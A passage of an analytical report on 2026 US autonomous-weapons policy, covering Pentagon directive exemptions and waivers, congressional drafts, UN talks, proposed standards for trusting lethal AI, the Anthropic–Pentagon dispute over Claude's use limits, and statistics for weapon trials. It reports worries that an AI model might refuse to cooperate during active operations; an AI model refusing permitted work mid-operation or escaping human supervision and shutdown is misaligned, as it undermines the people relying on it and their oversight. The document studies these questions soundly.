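Four kinds of weapon don't need the two senior approvals. These include semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode and autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, such as jammers that disable drones.

The other two kinds are defensive, and both require an operator who can step in. Supervised weapons may engage objects on their own to protect bases, ships and vehicles with people in them against sudden or massed attacks. They may also protect drones and uncrewed vessels on operations. All four kinds still need testing and a legal review, but they can be approved through an ordinary acquisition process.

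The defensive exemptions suit a gun like Phalanx, but they are harder to justify for Patriot. The exemption covers "materiel targets", which presumably include aircraft with pilots inside. A supervised Patriot battery in automatic mode would therefore seem to qualify, although Patriot units shot down two allied aircraft in 2003. The exemption also includes networked defence, so the weapon doesn't have to be at the base it protects.

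The exemption depends on use as well as design. If a commander sent a base's defensive drones to hunt for launch sites, that would no longer be local defence, and the directive would require specific approval.

### Changes and emergencies

Approval lasts only as long as the weapon and its task stay roughly the same. If the drone's algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differed "substantially" from what officials had approved, the Army would need a new senior review both before development and before fielding. For example, if the Army tested the drone on desert roads and then wanted to use it in a city, it would probably have to go through the reviews again.

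Software updates are a harder case. An engineer might adjust the drone's recognition software every two weeks. No single change might be substantial, but after a year the drone could be targeting quite different vehicles. The directive partly addresses this by requiring tests after each change to check that critical safety features still work, and monitoring to identify changes that need further testing. But the military service that owns the drone makes the initial decision on whether to submit it for a new review, and the working group advises on that decision only when asked.

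In cases of "urgent military need", any of the four officials involved can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the reviews. The waiver removes the senior approvals and their checklists, but not the separate requirement to test. The directive sets no time limit on the waiver. A provision in the AI legislation database ETO AGORA requires the secretary to notify Congress within 30 days of any waiver, giving the reasons, a description of the weapon and the expected duration.

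Outsiders can't easily see how closely the Pentagon follows such requirements. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey by the Government Accountability Office, the congressional watchdog, of officials responsible for ten of the department's more than 300 AI projects. Four said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the department's principles for responsible AI, which the directive applies to weapons. Three did not know whether anyone would monitor their system continuously once it was in use. The office that teaches the principles had filled three of its ten positions.

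Ten projects are a small sample. Some were at an early stage, not all were weapons, and most had taken at least initial steps to follow the principles. Still, three "don't knows" out of ten are worrying, because the Pentagon would need continuous monitoring to detect that an approved weapon had changed beyond what its approval covered.

### Pressure for speed in 2026

The targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April 2026 anticipates going beyond these arrangements. It foresees AI that initiates actions while humans monitor it, and warns that the speed of future war and adversaries' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", as NDTV reports. It acknowledges that such systems need "unambiguous ethical guidelines" but supplies none, and it also cautions against over-reliance on AI output. The doctrine explains how forces should plan attacks but doesn't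 approve any weapon, so a service that wanted a completely autonomous system would still have to meet the directive's requirements.

President Trump then ordered a new version of the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, gave the secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to issue it and required a review every year after that. CSIS notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision schedule. A yearly review makes some sense. Republican Senator Mike Rounds told NOTUS that new inventions can make a policy outdated within six months.

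The update has to be consistent with the memorandum's general policy, which requires agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" but also to ensure that AI is reliable, robust, steerable, controllable and rigorously tested. "Controllability" means being able to monitor a system and its results and "take corrective action as needed". An operator with a veto would satisfy this definition, and perhaps so would a unit that reviewed each day's strikes and changed the settings for the next day's. The definition does not require a person to approve an attack or to be able to stop one in progress.

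The memorandum also directs agencies to ensure that no company can disable or degrade an AI system that troops depend on. This came after a dispute with Anthropic, the maker of the AI model Claude. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons because it considered them not reliable enough. The Pentagon is not publicly known to use any such model inside an autonomous weapon. For a while, then, a supplier applied a reliability standard that the directive does not spell out.

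No updated directive appears to be public as of early December 2026, three months after the deadline. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* reported that the Pentagon had not released the update by late September. The Pentagon may have finished it and withheld it, as it withheld the April doctrine for two months until Bloomberg obtained it. For now, the 2023 version is the only public statement of what American officials must verify.

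A week after the memorandum, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, sent the defence secretary a letter with six questions. He worried that a hurried rewrite would compress testing. He asked about friendly fire, host-country civilians, whether the Pentagon briefs allies on autonomous weapons on their territory, and who in the Pentagon works on preventing civilian harm. In two of the questions, he raised the danger that an enemy could trick a hastily fielded weapon into killing allied soldiers or local civilians, in the hope that the host country would then close its bases to American forces. Ordinary trials could easily miss such a weakness, because an enemy would look for the weapon's worst case rather than its typical one. Gallego asked for answers by 26 June, and told NOTUS about a week after sending the letter that he had received none.

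Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 revision at the Pentagon, is less concerned. He told NOTUS that the military has its own reasons to want reliable weapons, and that the existing text was meant to adapt to new technology. He has a point, since soldiers don't want drones that attack them. But they have less incentive to prevent errors that hurt strangers far behind enemy lines than errors that hurt their own side. Horowitz does think Congress should write the human role in decisions about force into law.

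### What Congress might add

The Senate Armed Services Committee took up that idea in June, in its draft of the annual defence bill. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the draft would turn the directive's review process into law and create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. It would also forbid using AI to decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon. Most of the wording came from two Democrats, Coons and Reed (2026), in the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, and the Republican majority accepted it. The draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies.

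The draft is stricter than the directive in one respect. It would require systems to allow supervision by human operators, include a way to intervene or end an attack, and fail safely into manual control. Taken literally, this would rule out a drone that flies beyond radio range, or into jamming, and picks its own target there. Pentagon lawyers might reply that a drone with a radio allows for supervision even if the radio doesn't work over the target. Congress would have to settle that point for the requirement to have much effect.

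The draft also makes the Pentagon's operational testing office responsible for ensuring that weapons work against an enemy who adapts. The administration had asked to cut that office's budget by two-thirds.

The House draft covers software that makes recommendations, which the directive leaves out. It would require the Pentagon to write or revise guidelines for AI that recommends targets or materially influences decisions about using force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Neither chamber's wording appears to have become law so far. The Pentagon's plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command don't depend on quick action by Congress, because the memo that Vincent obtained provides for the secretary to delegate existing powers if legislation doesn't arrive.

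### When refusal needs a signature

In a September 2026 memo, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the officials who approve counter-drone equipment to treat their own delays as an operational risk (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). Unauthorised drones had been appearing over American bases more often, and commanders were waiting months for permission to use equipment against them.

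According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, officials are to issue interim or conditional approvals when testing points to low or manageable risk, so that operators can use a system while others finish the paperwork. Under the memo, lawyers should complete a weapon review within 10 days of receiving the information they need. A service may not repeat another's safety review of the same system and use unless something material has changed. Anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to a counter-drone task force.

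The memo does not amend Directive 3000.09. According to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *United States*, which carries the Pentagon's announcement, the memo also leaves the rules for operating these defences unchanged. Many of these defences have no autonomous mode, and others would fall under the exemption for supervised defence against objects. The memo's reasoning is also sound up to a point, because a base that waits six months for a jammer is exposed in the meantime.

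The memo makes refusing harder than approving. An official who says no must write a justification, which goes to a task force charged with removing obstacles, while the memo requires nothing similar of one who says yes too early. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a corrected version of 5 November has officials record each delay or denial as a "risk of inaction". The corrected version also dropped a sentence promising a coordinated fielding review. That may be only an editorial change, since the sentence named a legal post that the correction removed throughout, and legal reviews continue. If the updated directive applied this approach to weapons that attack, the burden of proof would move from those who want to field a weapon to those who want to wait.

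### Britain's principle

British policy has no public counterpart to the two American checklists. The Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy on AI requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This can mean supervising a weapon in real time or setting its limits beforehand. The phrase has the same weakness as the American "appropriate levels of human judgment", since the military decides what is appropriate. Without a published checklist, outsiders have even less to check that decision against.

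In 2026 Britain was considering letting AI choose targets in war, according to a Financial Times report mentioned in 72news.ru's *Bloomberg узнал о внедрении Пентагоном ИИ при выборе военных целей*. The official phrase might not have to change if that happened, because it already allows for limits set beforehand.

### What the UN text lost

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The talks work by consensus, so a single country can block a proposal that all the others support. Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025) names India, Israel, Russia and the United States as the countries that have most often used this to stop negotiations on a binding treaty. In the UN General Assembly, where a majority is enough, 166 countries voted for a resolution on these weapons in December 2024. Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted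 against it.

A group of government experts was meanwhile working on a text that might become such a treaty. On the last day of its September 2026 session, American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising it. IANS reports that they removed the requirement that weapons operate in a "predictable" and "reliable" manner, a provision that humans review AI-identified military targets before an attack, and another on ethical considerations. Its report relays a Washington Post investigation based on documents and three people who knew of the closed talks. According to Human Rights Watch, references to explaining and tracing a system's decisions were also removed.

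The provision on human review mattered most for weapons that act alone. If it had become binding, a drone could not have attacked a lorry it had found on its own, however good the drone's record. Under the remaining text, complying with international law still requires human control and judgement, but a government can claim to have exercised both by setting limits before launch.

Neither government answered the Post's questions about the changes. In earlier sessions, both had argued that existing humanitarian law already covers these weapons. Russia added that each state should decide how humans keep control, while American diplomats argued that accurate autonomous weapons could spare civilians. President Trump's objection is broader. RTVI, a Russian-language broadcaster, quotes him telling the UN on 22 September that the United States rejects any "globalist" scheme to control AI. A practical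 argument, which the diplomats may or may not have made, is that a rule that a person must review every target identified by AI could prohibit the automatic missile defences that navies have relied on for decades.

That argument doesn't explain the deletion of "reliable" and "predictable". The Pentagon's own directive requires weapons to "function as anticipated", and its AI principles include reliability and traceability. American diplomats were therefore removing requirements from the international text that roughly match the Pentagon's own. They may have objected more to being bound by the requirements than to their content. A president can have a directive rewritten in 90 days and a deputy secretary can waive its reviews, but a treaty is much harder to escape. Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch warned that the weaker text could let machines make life-and-death decisions without effective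 human control, which would lead to more harm to civilians and less accountability.

The convention's members met again from 16 to 20 November to decide what to do with the text. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. According to Khaama Press's *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, about 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal.

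Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that a compromise reached early on 21 November gives government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and stressed that a binding treaty is still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. It wants a ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly, and limits on the rest.

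Campaigners were harsher. WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report, quotes the campaign group Stop Killer Robots on a "watered-down mandate". The critics have a point about timing, because Ukraine was already using thousands of AI-guided Hornets a month in 2026 and the experts have until 2028. But the mandate gives the experts something to write, which a decade of discussion had not, and they could restore the September deletions if Washington and Moscow agreed.

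## Which standards have been proposed for trusting a system

Official rules require "appropriate" human judgment and "acceptable" risk but set no threshold for either. Engineers, lawyers, philosophers and humanitarian organisations have proposed more definite standards. Some would compare a weapon's performance with that of soldiers or with a fixed error limit. Others would ask whether the weapon complies with the law, whether its user understands it well enough, or whether it has qualified for something like a licence. Some people hold that no level of performance could justify letting a machine kill. The same weapon can meet one of these standards and fail another.

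### No worse than soldiers

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, proposed the best-known standard based on comparison with people. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* (2013), he argues that a weapon should follow the law of war better than soldiers do, while performing the mission at least as well. A robot has no anger or fear, and because it doesn't need to protect itself, it can hold its fire when the target is uncertain. It also need not fit new information into existing beliefs as people tend to, a habit Arkin links to the American cruiser Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. He expects machines to reach this standard eventually, but "not soon and not easily".

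Under one proposed standard, a force would pick one task, find out how often soldiers attack the wrong people or objects while doing it, and show that the weapon does so less often. In *The question of autonomous systems is not why but how*, Arkin (2020) would keep autonomous weapons out of war until this has been shown, and would ban them if they turned out not to reduce harm to civilians.

The earlier article measures compliance with the law, while the later one measures civilian casualties. These differ because a lawful attack can kill bystanders. Speed also matters, because a machine that errs half as often per attack but carries out four times as many attacks will hit twice as many wrong targets.

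It is also unclear which humans a system should be compared with. *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems* interprets Arkin's standard as performing better than the average soldier. Suppose that average crews choose the wrong target in 6 per cent of attacks and the best crews in 2 per cent. A machine with an error rate of 4 per cent would pass, but replacing the best crews with it would double their error rate. The fairest comparison may be with a soldier who has good software, the combination Ramos favours, since it might outperform both the soldier and the machine alone.

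The human error rate is mostly unknown. Arkin relies heavily on a 2006 survey by the US Army's surgeon general, in which 17 per cent of soldiers and marines in Iraq said that all civilians should be treated as insurgents. The survey measured attitudes in one war and doesn't show how often drone crews mistake civilian vehicles for military ones.

Averages can also hide rare catastrophes. If human crews hit the wrong target in 500 of 10,000 attacks and killed two civilians each time, they would kill 1,000 people. A machine that made only 200 such mistakes in the same number of attacks would kill 400. If it also sank a ferry with 500 people aboard, its total would be 900, still lower than the crews' total. A second such sinking would raise it to 1,400. A trial of 1,000 attacks would probably include no ferry sinkings.

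The comparison is still worth making. If a machine halved civilian deaths, refusing to use it would mean more civilians died, and Arkin suggests there might then be a moral duty to use it. But the evidence would have to come from a narrow task, such as Arkin's examples of clearing rooms, countering snipers and guarding the perimeter of a demilitarised zone. Clearing rooms is a surprising choice, since Ramos considers close combat among civilians the worst place for such weapons.

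### A fixed limit, scaled to the harm

Engineers in other fields often set a maximum failure rate without comparing it to human performance. For a large airliner to be certified, a failure that could destroy the aircraft must happen less than about once in a billion flight hours, while less serious failures may happen more often. Weapons could have a similar limit, which would be lower when the likely harm was greater.

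Suppose a government accepts one accidental civilian death per hundred attacks. The highest acceptable wrong-target rate is then 0.01 divided by the average number of civilians a mistaken attack kills. On a nearly empty sea that average might be 0.2, so the weapon could choose the wrong target in 5 per cent of attacks. On a crowded street it might be ten, and the limit would fall to 0.1 per cent.

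Browne and Bailey (2025) argue in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* that a 5 per cent error rate in ideal conditions may or may not be tolerable, depending on whether the AI system controls a lethal weapon or only makes recommendations. They would require decision-makers to give a good reason for accepting the risk in each use.

The main advantage of a fixed limit is that officials can write it down before they see the results. Choosing the number is difficult. A limit taken from aviation may not suit weapons, because airline passengers choose to fly and benefit from it, whereas civilians in a war zone have not agreed to the risk. Unlike the weather an airliner flies through, an enemy will also look for conditions in which the weapon fails. Confirming that a weapon meets a very low limit takes a great many trials.

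A fixed limit on the error rate can also prevent an improvement. If soldiers err in 6 per cent of attacks and the limit is 1 per cent, a machine that errs in 3 per cent does not meet the standard, and soldiers continue to make the attacks. To be consistent, supporters of the limit would have to apply it to soldiers as well, which few armed forces would accept.

### Lawful use

Three rules of the law of war matter most here. Distinction requires attacking only fighters and military objects, and sparing anyone who is surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. Precautions include checking the target, choosing weapons and times that reduce the harm, and calling off an attack that turns out to be wrong.

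These duties fall on people, so a weapon doesn't have to make legal judgments as long as a commander can use it lawfully. A gunner can lawfully fire an artillery shell at an isolated bunker even though the shell cannot tell a soldier from a child. But the more a commander leaves undecided at launch, the more the machine's abilities matter. If a drone flies without a radio link, either it must be able to detect a bus that arrives beside the target or the commander must have good reason to expect none.

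Testers can partly measure distinction by counting how often the system mistakes a civilian lorry for a military one. Distinguishing between people is much harder than distinguishing between vehicles, and Arkin lists recognising those who can no longer fight among the profound unsolved problems.

Proportionality is hard to measure because civilian lives and military advantage have no common unit. Suppose that destroying a bridge would delay an enemy column by six hours and would probably kill five civilians. Software can estimate the deaths and perhaps the delay, but the value of the delay depends on the rest of the battle and may change by the afternoon. Reasonable commanders might disagree about whether to approve the strike.

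Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, discusses this kind of case in general terms: weighing the reasons may not single out one best action. A tester then has no correct answer to compare with the system's. A panel of military lawyers could still identify gross errors, such as a decision to kill fifty civilians to destroy one lorry. In close cases, though, a high score would show only that the system's judgments resemble the panel's.

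A legal standard also sets no maximum error rate. A commander who took every feasible precaution may have acted lawfully even if the attack killed the wrong people. That is a sensible way to judge a person's conduct, but it helps little in deciding whether to use a weapon 10,000 times.

### Prediction and explanation

The Red Cross has proposed banning autonomous weapons whose effects their users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. An officer should be able to state before launch what kinds of things the weapon will attack, where and for how long, and what will happen to the surroundings. Afterwards, someone should be able to explain why it attacked what it did.

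A weapon with a simple mechanism can still have unpredictable effects. A land mine explodes under anything heavy enough, but the soldier who lays it cannot know who will step on it. The reverse happens with image recognition, which may be right 98 times in 100 although its user cannot say which two cases will go wrong. Browne and Bailey write that it can be practically impossible to trace how a large neural network turns an input into an output. Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro (2026), in *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military*, warn that interactions among a system's many parts can produce behaviour that nobody programmed, including inaccurate targeting.

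One reply is that people are opaque too. A soldier who fired at the wrong house can give reasons, but may have made them up afterwards. An officer also does not need to understand a missile's software to know what it will hit when only one ship is within range. This seems right about prediction, since tight limits on place and time can make even an opaque machine's effects predictable.

The standard is less convincing for explanation. If investigators cannot discover why a drone hit a bus, engineers cannot be confident that they have fixed the fault. It also has the same weakness as official policy, because somebody still has to decide how much understanding is "sufficient".

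### Licences and readiness levels

A pilot's licence covers particular aircraft and conditions. Someone qualified to fly a light aircraft in clear weather isn't allowed to fly an airliner or fly through cloud, and has to pass further checks to keep flying. A weapon could have a similar licence, limited to the target types, places, times, weather and enemy countermeasures for which it had passed its tests. Any use outside those conditions would need a new licence.

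The comparison with pilots has limits. An examiner who watches a pilot handle three emergencies well can reasonably expect competence in a fourth. AI is more brittle, as Browne and Bailey explain, and the limits of its competence are hard to anticipate. A pilot who sees cloud ahead can turn back, but a weapon may not detect that it has left the conditions it is licensed for. Aviation authorities are also usually separate from airlines, whereas an armed force would probably examine its own weapons.

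Browne and Bailey propose a more detailed version for AI. Armed forces already grade new technology on a scale of technology readiness levels, from 1 for basic principles to 9 for a system proven in operation. An AI model might reach level 7, a prototype in an operational environment, and still fail when it receives data unlike its training data. They would therefore add five gates, and a system would have to reach a minimum standard at each:

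- Alignment: the system stays within the commander's goals and rules, so that a drone respects a ceasefire or a no-strike zone.
- Justified confidence: test results support trust in it, including under stress and with human operators.
- Governance: people keep track of its versions, monitor it and can shut it down.
- Data readiness: its training and test data are good enough for the mission.
- Human readiness: its operators have suitable training and know its limits.

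The gates improve on a single scale because they prevent a high accuracy score from making up for untrained operators, but they still need a pass mark. Browne and Bailey accept that what counts as "aligned enough" is partly a value judgment, and that statistical confidence may take thousands of simulated missions. A licence or a readiness level is therefore best seen as a way to organise the decision, with the examiner still having to take the pass mark from one of the other standards.

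### When no performance is enough

Some objections would apply even to a machine that never hit the wrong target. The philosopher Robert Sparrow raised one in 2007. He argued that a war can be just only if someone can answer for the deaths in it, and that it is hard to find that person when a weapon is sufficiently autonomous. The programmers may have warned that it could behave unexpectedly, the commander did not choose the target, and the machine cannot meaningfully take the blame. *Robots and Respect* mentions a demanding definition of autonomy under which a system would be a moral agent with free will, responsible for its own actions, but nobody seriously describes an existing weapon that way.

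In 2009, Ramos ordered fire on the wrong place and immediately told the commander that the decision and the responsibility were Ramos's own. It is less clear who could take responsibility after a drone swarm went looking for tanks that had scattered from their formation. Just Security notes that it is uncertain whether or how the commander who approved the original target would be responsible if the swarm carried out an unlawful attack.

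Arkin replies that a human must always bear responsibility, whether a scientist, an industrialist, a policymaker, a commander or a soldier. A government could name a responsible officer in advance, but *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) points out that criminal guilt usually requires knowledge, intention and a real opportunity to act otherwise. Blaming an officer who had none of these would be unfair, and a court might refuse to convict.

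The argument from dignity holds that when a machine matches a person to a pattern and kills them, it treats a human life as data, and nobody has considered whether this particular person should die. Critics usually reply that artillery crews also rarely see the people they kill, and that soldiers sometimes kill out of hatred, which doesn't respect the victim's dignity either. If autonomous weapons killed fewer civilians, people who rejected them on this ground would have to accept more civilian deaths.

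The Red Cross proposes a middle position, which would ban only autonomous weapons that target people and restrict those that target objects. This distinction fits the practical evidence as well as the ethical argument, because it is harder for software to recognise a combatant than a warship. But a weapon that targets a tank will usually kill its crew, and the dignity argument would seem to protect them too. That argument is most persuasive against weapons that target people by their appearance, and gives little reason to object to those that shoot down missiles.

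### Meaningful human control

"Meaningful human control" became a popular phrase in this debate because people could agree on it without agreeing on what it meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven tried to give it a definite meaning. They started from a philosophical theory in which people are responsible for their ordinary actions only if they can respond to reasons and the decision is really their own. From this they derived two conditions for machines.

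The first condition, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. If the presence of refugees is a reason not to attack a road, their arrival should change what the system does. The other condition, tracing, requires that people can trace the outcome to at least one human in the chain of design and use. Kozlovski explains that this person must be able to understand what the system can do and appreciate their own responsibility for it, so naming someone at random after an accident would not be enough.

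"System" here includes the people and procedures around the machine. A radar-hunting drone cannot recognize airports, but if its planners keep it away from them, the system as a whole still responds to the reason for sparing them. By the same standard, an officer who approves targets with no information and no time lacks meaningful control, because the officer causes attacks but cannot respond to the reasons against them.

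The account greatly weakens the responsibility objection, because a force can design a system so that someone is responsible, but it demands a lot to achieve this. Kozlovski argues that both conditions become problematic when the reasons don't settle what to do. In the bridge example, setting a machine to always approve such strikes fixes one answer to an open moral question, and the officer who signs may be unable to explain why that answer was right.

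In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) object for a different reason. They think "control" assumes a machine with little autonomy and a human who micromanages it. They prefer to start from "mission command", in which a commander states the intent, the acceptable risk and the desired outcome, and trusts subordinates to decide how to achieve it. This objection is stronger against rules that require a person to start every attack than against Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, who explicitly allow high autonomy. Mission command also depends on mutual trust and a shared understanding of the task, which a human subordinate can check by asking about an unclear order. Hepworth and colleagues themselves question whether all of its principles can apply to machines.

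### One drone at sea and in a city

Suppose the weapon in the earlier example, which hunts military radars for thirty minutes inside a checked area of open sea, is a drone that picks the wrong transmitter in 2 per cent of attacks wherever it flies. A force also sends it to search a city for thirty minutes. Enemy radars there are parked between apartment blocks, and their crews switch them off and move them.

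| Standard | At sea | In the city |
|---|---|---|
| No worse than soldiers | Probably passes, since a crew would also rely mainly on the signal | Fails against a crew with a good camera, but might pass against artillery |
| Fixed limit from the earlier example | Passes: 2% is below 5% | Fails: 2% is twenty times the limit of 0.1% |
| Lawful use | Usually possible within the checked area | Doubtful, because nobody can weigh the civilian harm before the drone finds a radar |
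| Prediction and explanation | Passes if the area stays clear | Fails, because the drone's user cannot predict what will be next to the target |
| Licence | Passes if its tests covered this use | Fails until it has passed tests in cities |
| No machine may kill | Fails if there are people aboard the ship | Fails |
| Red Cross rule on targeting people | Allows it with limits, since the target is an object | Doesn't prohibit it as an anti-personnel weapon, but other limits would probably rule it out |

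The software and its wrong-target rate are the same in both columns. Most verdicts change because the radar's surroundings differ, and they would change again if a ferry entered the area at sea. The comparison with soldiers gives the least stable result. If the army would otherwise shell the whole neighbourhood, the drone may be the less harmful choice, even though it fails nearly every other standard.

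### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Somebody also has to decide which standard applies and whether a system meets it, and the 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon was about who that should be. American defence agencies had used the company's model, Claude, since 2024, and the terms for military use prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon asked the company in late 2025 to permit "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two.

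In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive accepted that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical for national defence (Amodei, 2026). His main objection was that the most advanced AI systems "are simply not reliable enough" to power them today. Anthropic offered to work with the Pentagon on improving reliability, but according to Amodei the Pentagon did not accept. In an earlier email, he had said that the company's limits came from knowledge of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and not from second-guessing military operations.

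Anthropic's statement gives no error rate and describes no test that would change the company's mind. Besides reliability, it applies two other standards: how a system compares with the judgment of professional troops, and whether guardrails exist, which they don't yet. Reliability was also not the company's only motive, since it told the court that giving up the limits would contradict its founding purpose.

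At a meeting on 24 February, Defense Secretary Hegseth called the concerns "understandable" and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", but said other suppliers would never hold "veto power" over the department. Officials feared a supplier's objections could interrupt an operation. An Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation, reportedly the capture of Venezuela's president. Under Secretary Emil Michael also said Anthropic had expected the Pentagon to call the company in real time when it wanted an exception. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports the department's concern that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during active operations.

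There seems to be little reason to fear a sudden shutdown of models already in use. The district court found it undisputed that Anthropic could not alter or switch off a deployed model, or see what the military asked it. The concern is more serious for later versions, because the company trains its restrictions into the model and the military will eventually need a newer one.

The Pentagon's position also has a democratic argument in its favor. Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict* quotes Todd Blanche, then the acting attorney general, as saying that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company". Few people would want missile manufacturers to approve targets. But the "all lawful uses" standard covers only legality, and the software may not work well enough for some lawful uses. An aircraft manufacturer can state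 that a wing will fail above a certain speed without claiming authority over the air force. Anthropic went further by making its limit a condition of the contract, though it also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products on 27 February, and Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk. A district court ruled in August that this was unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. In September another court upheld Claude's exclusion from Pentagon systems under a different law. *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the judges had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but held that its motives did not matter. *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the dissenting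 judge thought Congress had not meant the law to cover a contractor that openly enforces its restrictions.

Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November. The rulings so far concern free speech, fair procedure and procurement law. Neither court had to decide whether Claude was reliable enough to control a weapon.

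## What trials can show before a system is fielded

Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed about who should judge whether an AI system is reliable enough, but whoever judges it needs measurements. Before a weapon reaches combat, those measurements come mainly from trials. Trials are good at revealing common errors but much worse at ruling out rare errors, or errors that an enemy works to cause.

### How many clean trials it takes

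Suppose a drone selects a target n times in trials and is right every time. Its true wrong-target rate, p, could still be above zero. If the trials are independent, the chance that all n selections are right is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians usually look for the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 per cent. Setting (1 − p)^n = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. Since ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, p ≈ 3/n.

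Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule of three to surgeons who read or write reports of operations without complications. By this rule, a weapon must make about 3,000 target selections without a mistake to show that its wrong-target rate is below 1 in 1,000.

If the drone makes one error, the tester has to add the chance of exactly one error, so the equation becomes (1 − p)^n + np(1 − p)^(n − 1) = 0.05. For an error rate of 1 in 1,000, n is about 4,700. The table gives the number of trials for three limits, two of them from the earlier example of a limit scaled to the harm.

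| Wrong-target rate to rule out | No errors | One error | Two errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (nearly empty sea) | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 0.1% (crowded street) | about 3,000 | about 4,700 | about 6,300 |

These are numbers of selections, and a cautious system makes few of them. At the strictest threshold in the first section's example, the software selected 52 of every 1,000 objects it observed, so testers would have to show it about 58,000 objects to get 3,000 selections. Small trials cannot rule out high error rates. By the same reasoning, even a drone that hit three times out of three in Ukraine's September test of guidance modules could have a true miss rate as high as 63 per cent.

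A good weapon can also fail a demanding test. A drone with a true error rate of 1 in 10,000, ten times better than required, still has about a 26 per cent chance of making at least one mistake in 3,000 trials. Testers might then want to continue to 4,700 trials, but they have to allow for this when they design the test. If they just add trials whenever the first 3,000 contain one error, a drone with a true error rate of 1 in 1,000 will have a nearly 8 per cent chance of passing, up from 5 per cent.

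The 3/n figure is an upper limit on the failure rate, not the most likely value. In *Estimating Event Probabilities using Zero Failure Data*, Breitung and Maes (2015) prefer an estimate of 1/(n + 2), which is about 1 in 3,000 after 3,000 trials without a failure. A planner might reasonably use that estimate to predict losses, but an official deciding whether to let the weapon act alone needs the upper limit, which is 1 in 1,000.

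Knowledge from outside the trials can change how much testing a system needs. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, asked how far driverless cars would have to drive without a fatality to show that they are as safe as human drivers. The usual calculation gives 275 million miles. An assessor who was already 90 per cent sure that the cars were a hundred times safer than people would need 69 million, while one who was 10 per cent sure would need 476 million. That initial confidence needs a basis, such as a simple backup device that engineers can verify by conventional means. A weapon could have a similar device to disarm it outside a set area, but engineers have no comparable way to prove that its recognition software is correct.

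### Why war breaks the calculation

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the attacks the weapon will later make, but neither assumption can be relied on in war.

Testers rarely have 3,000 separate situations. They might fly thirty passes a day for a hundred days over the same range, with the same vehicles parked on it. If the light and the weather make all the passes on a given day succeed or fail together, the testers have only about 100 independent trials, and the upper limit is 3 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent.

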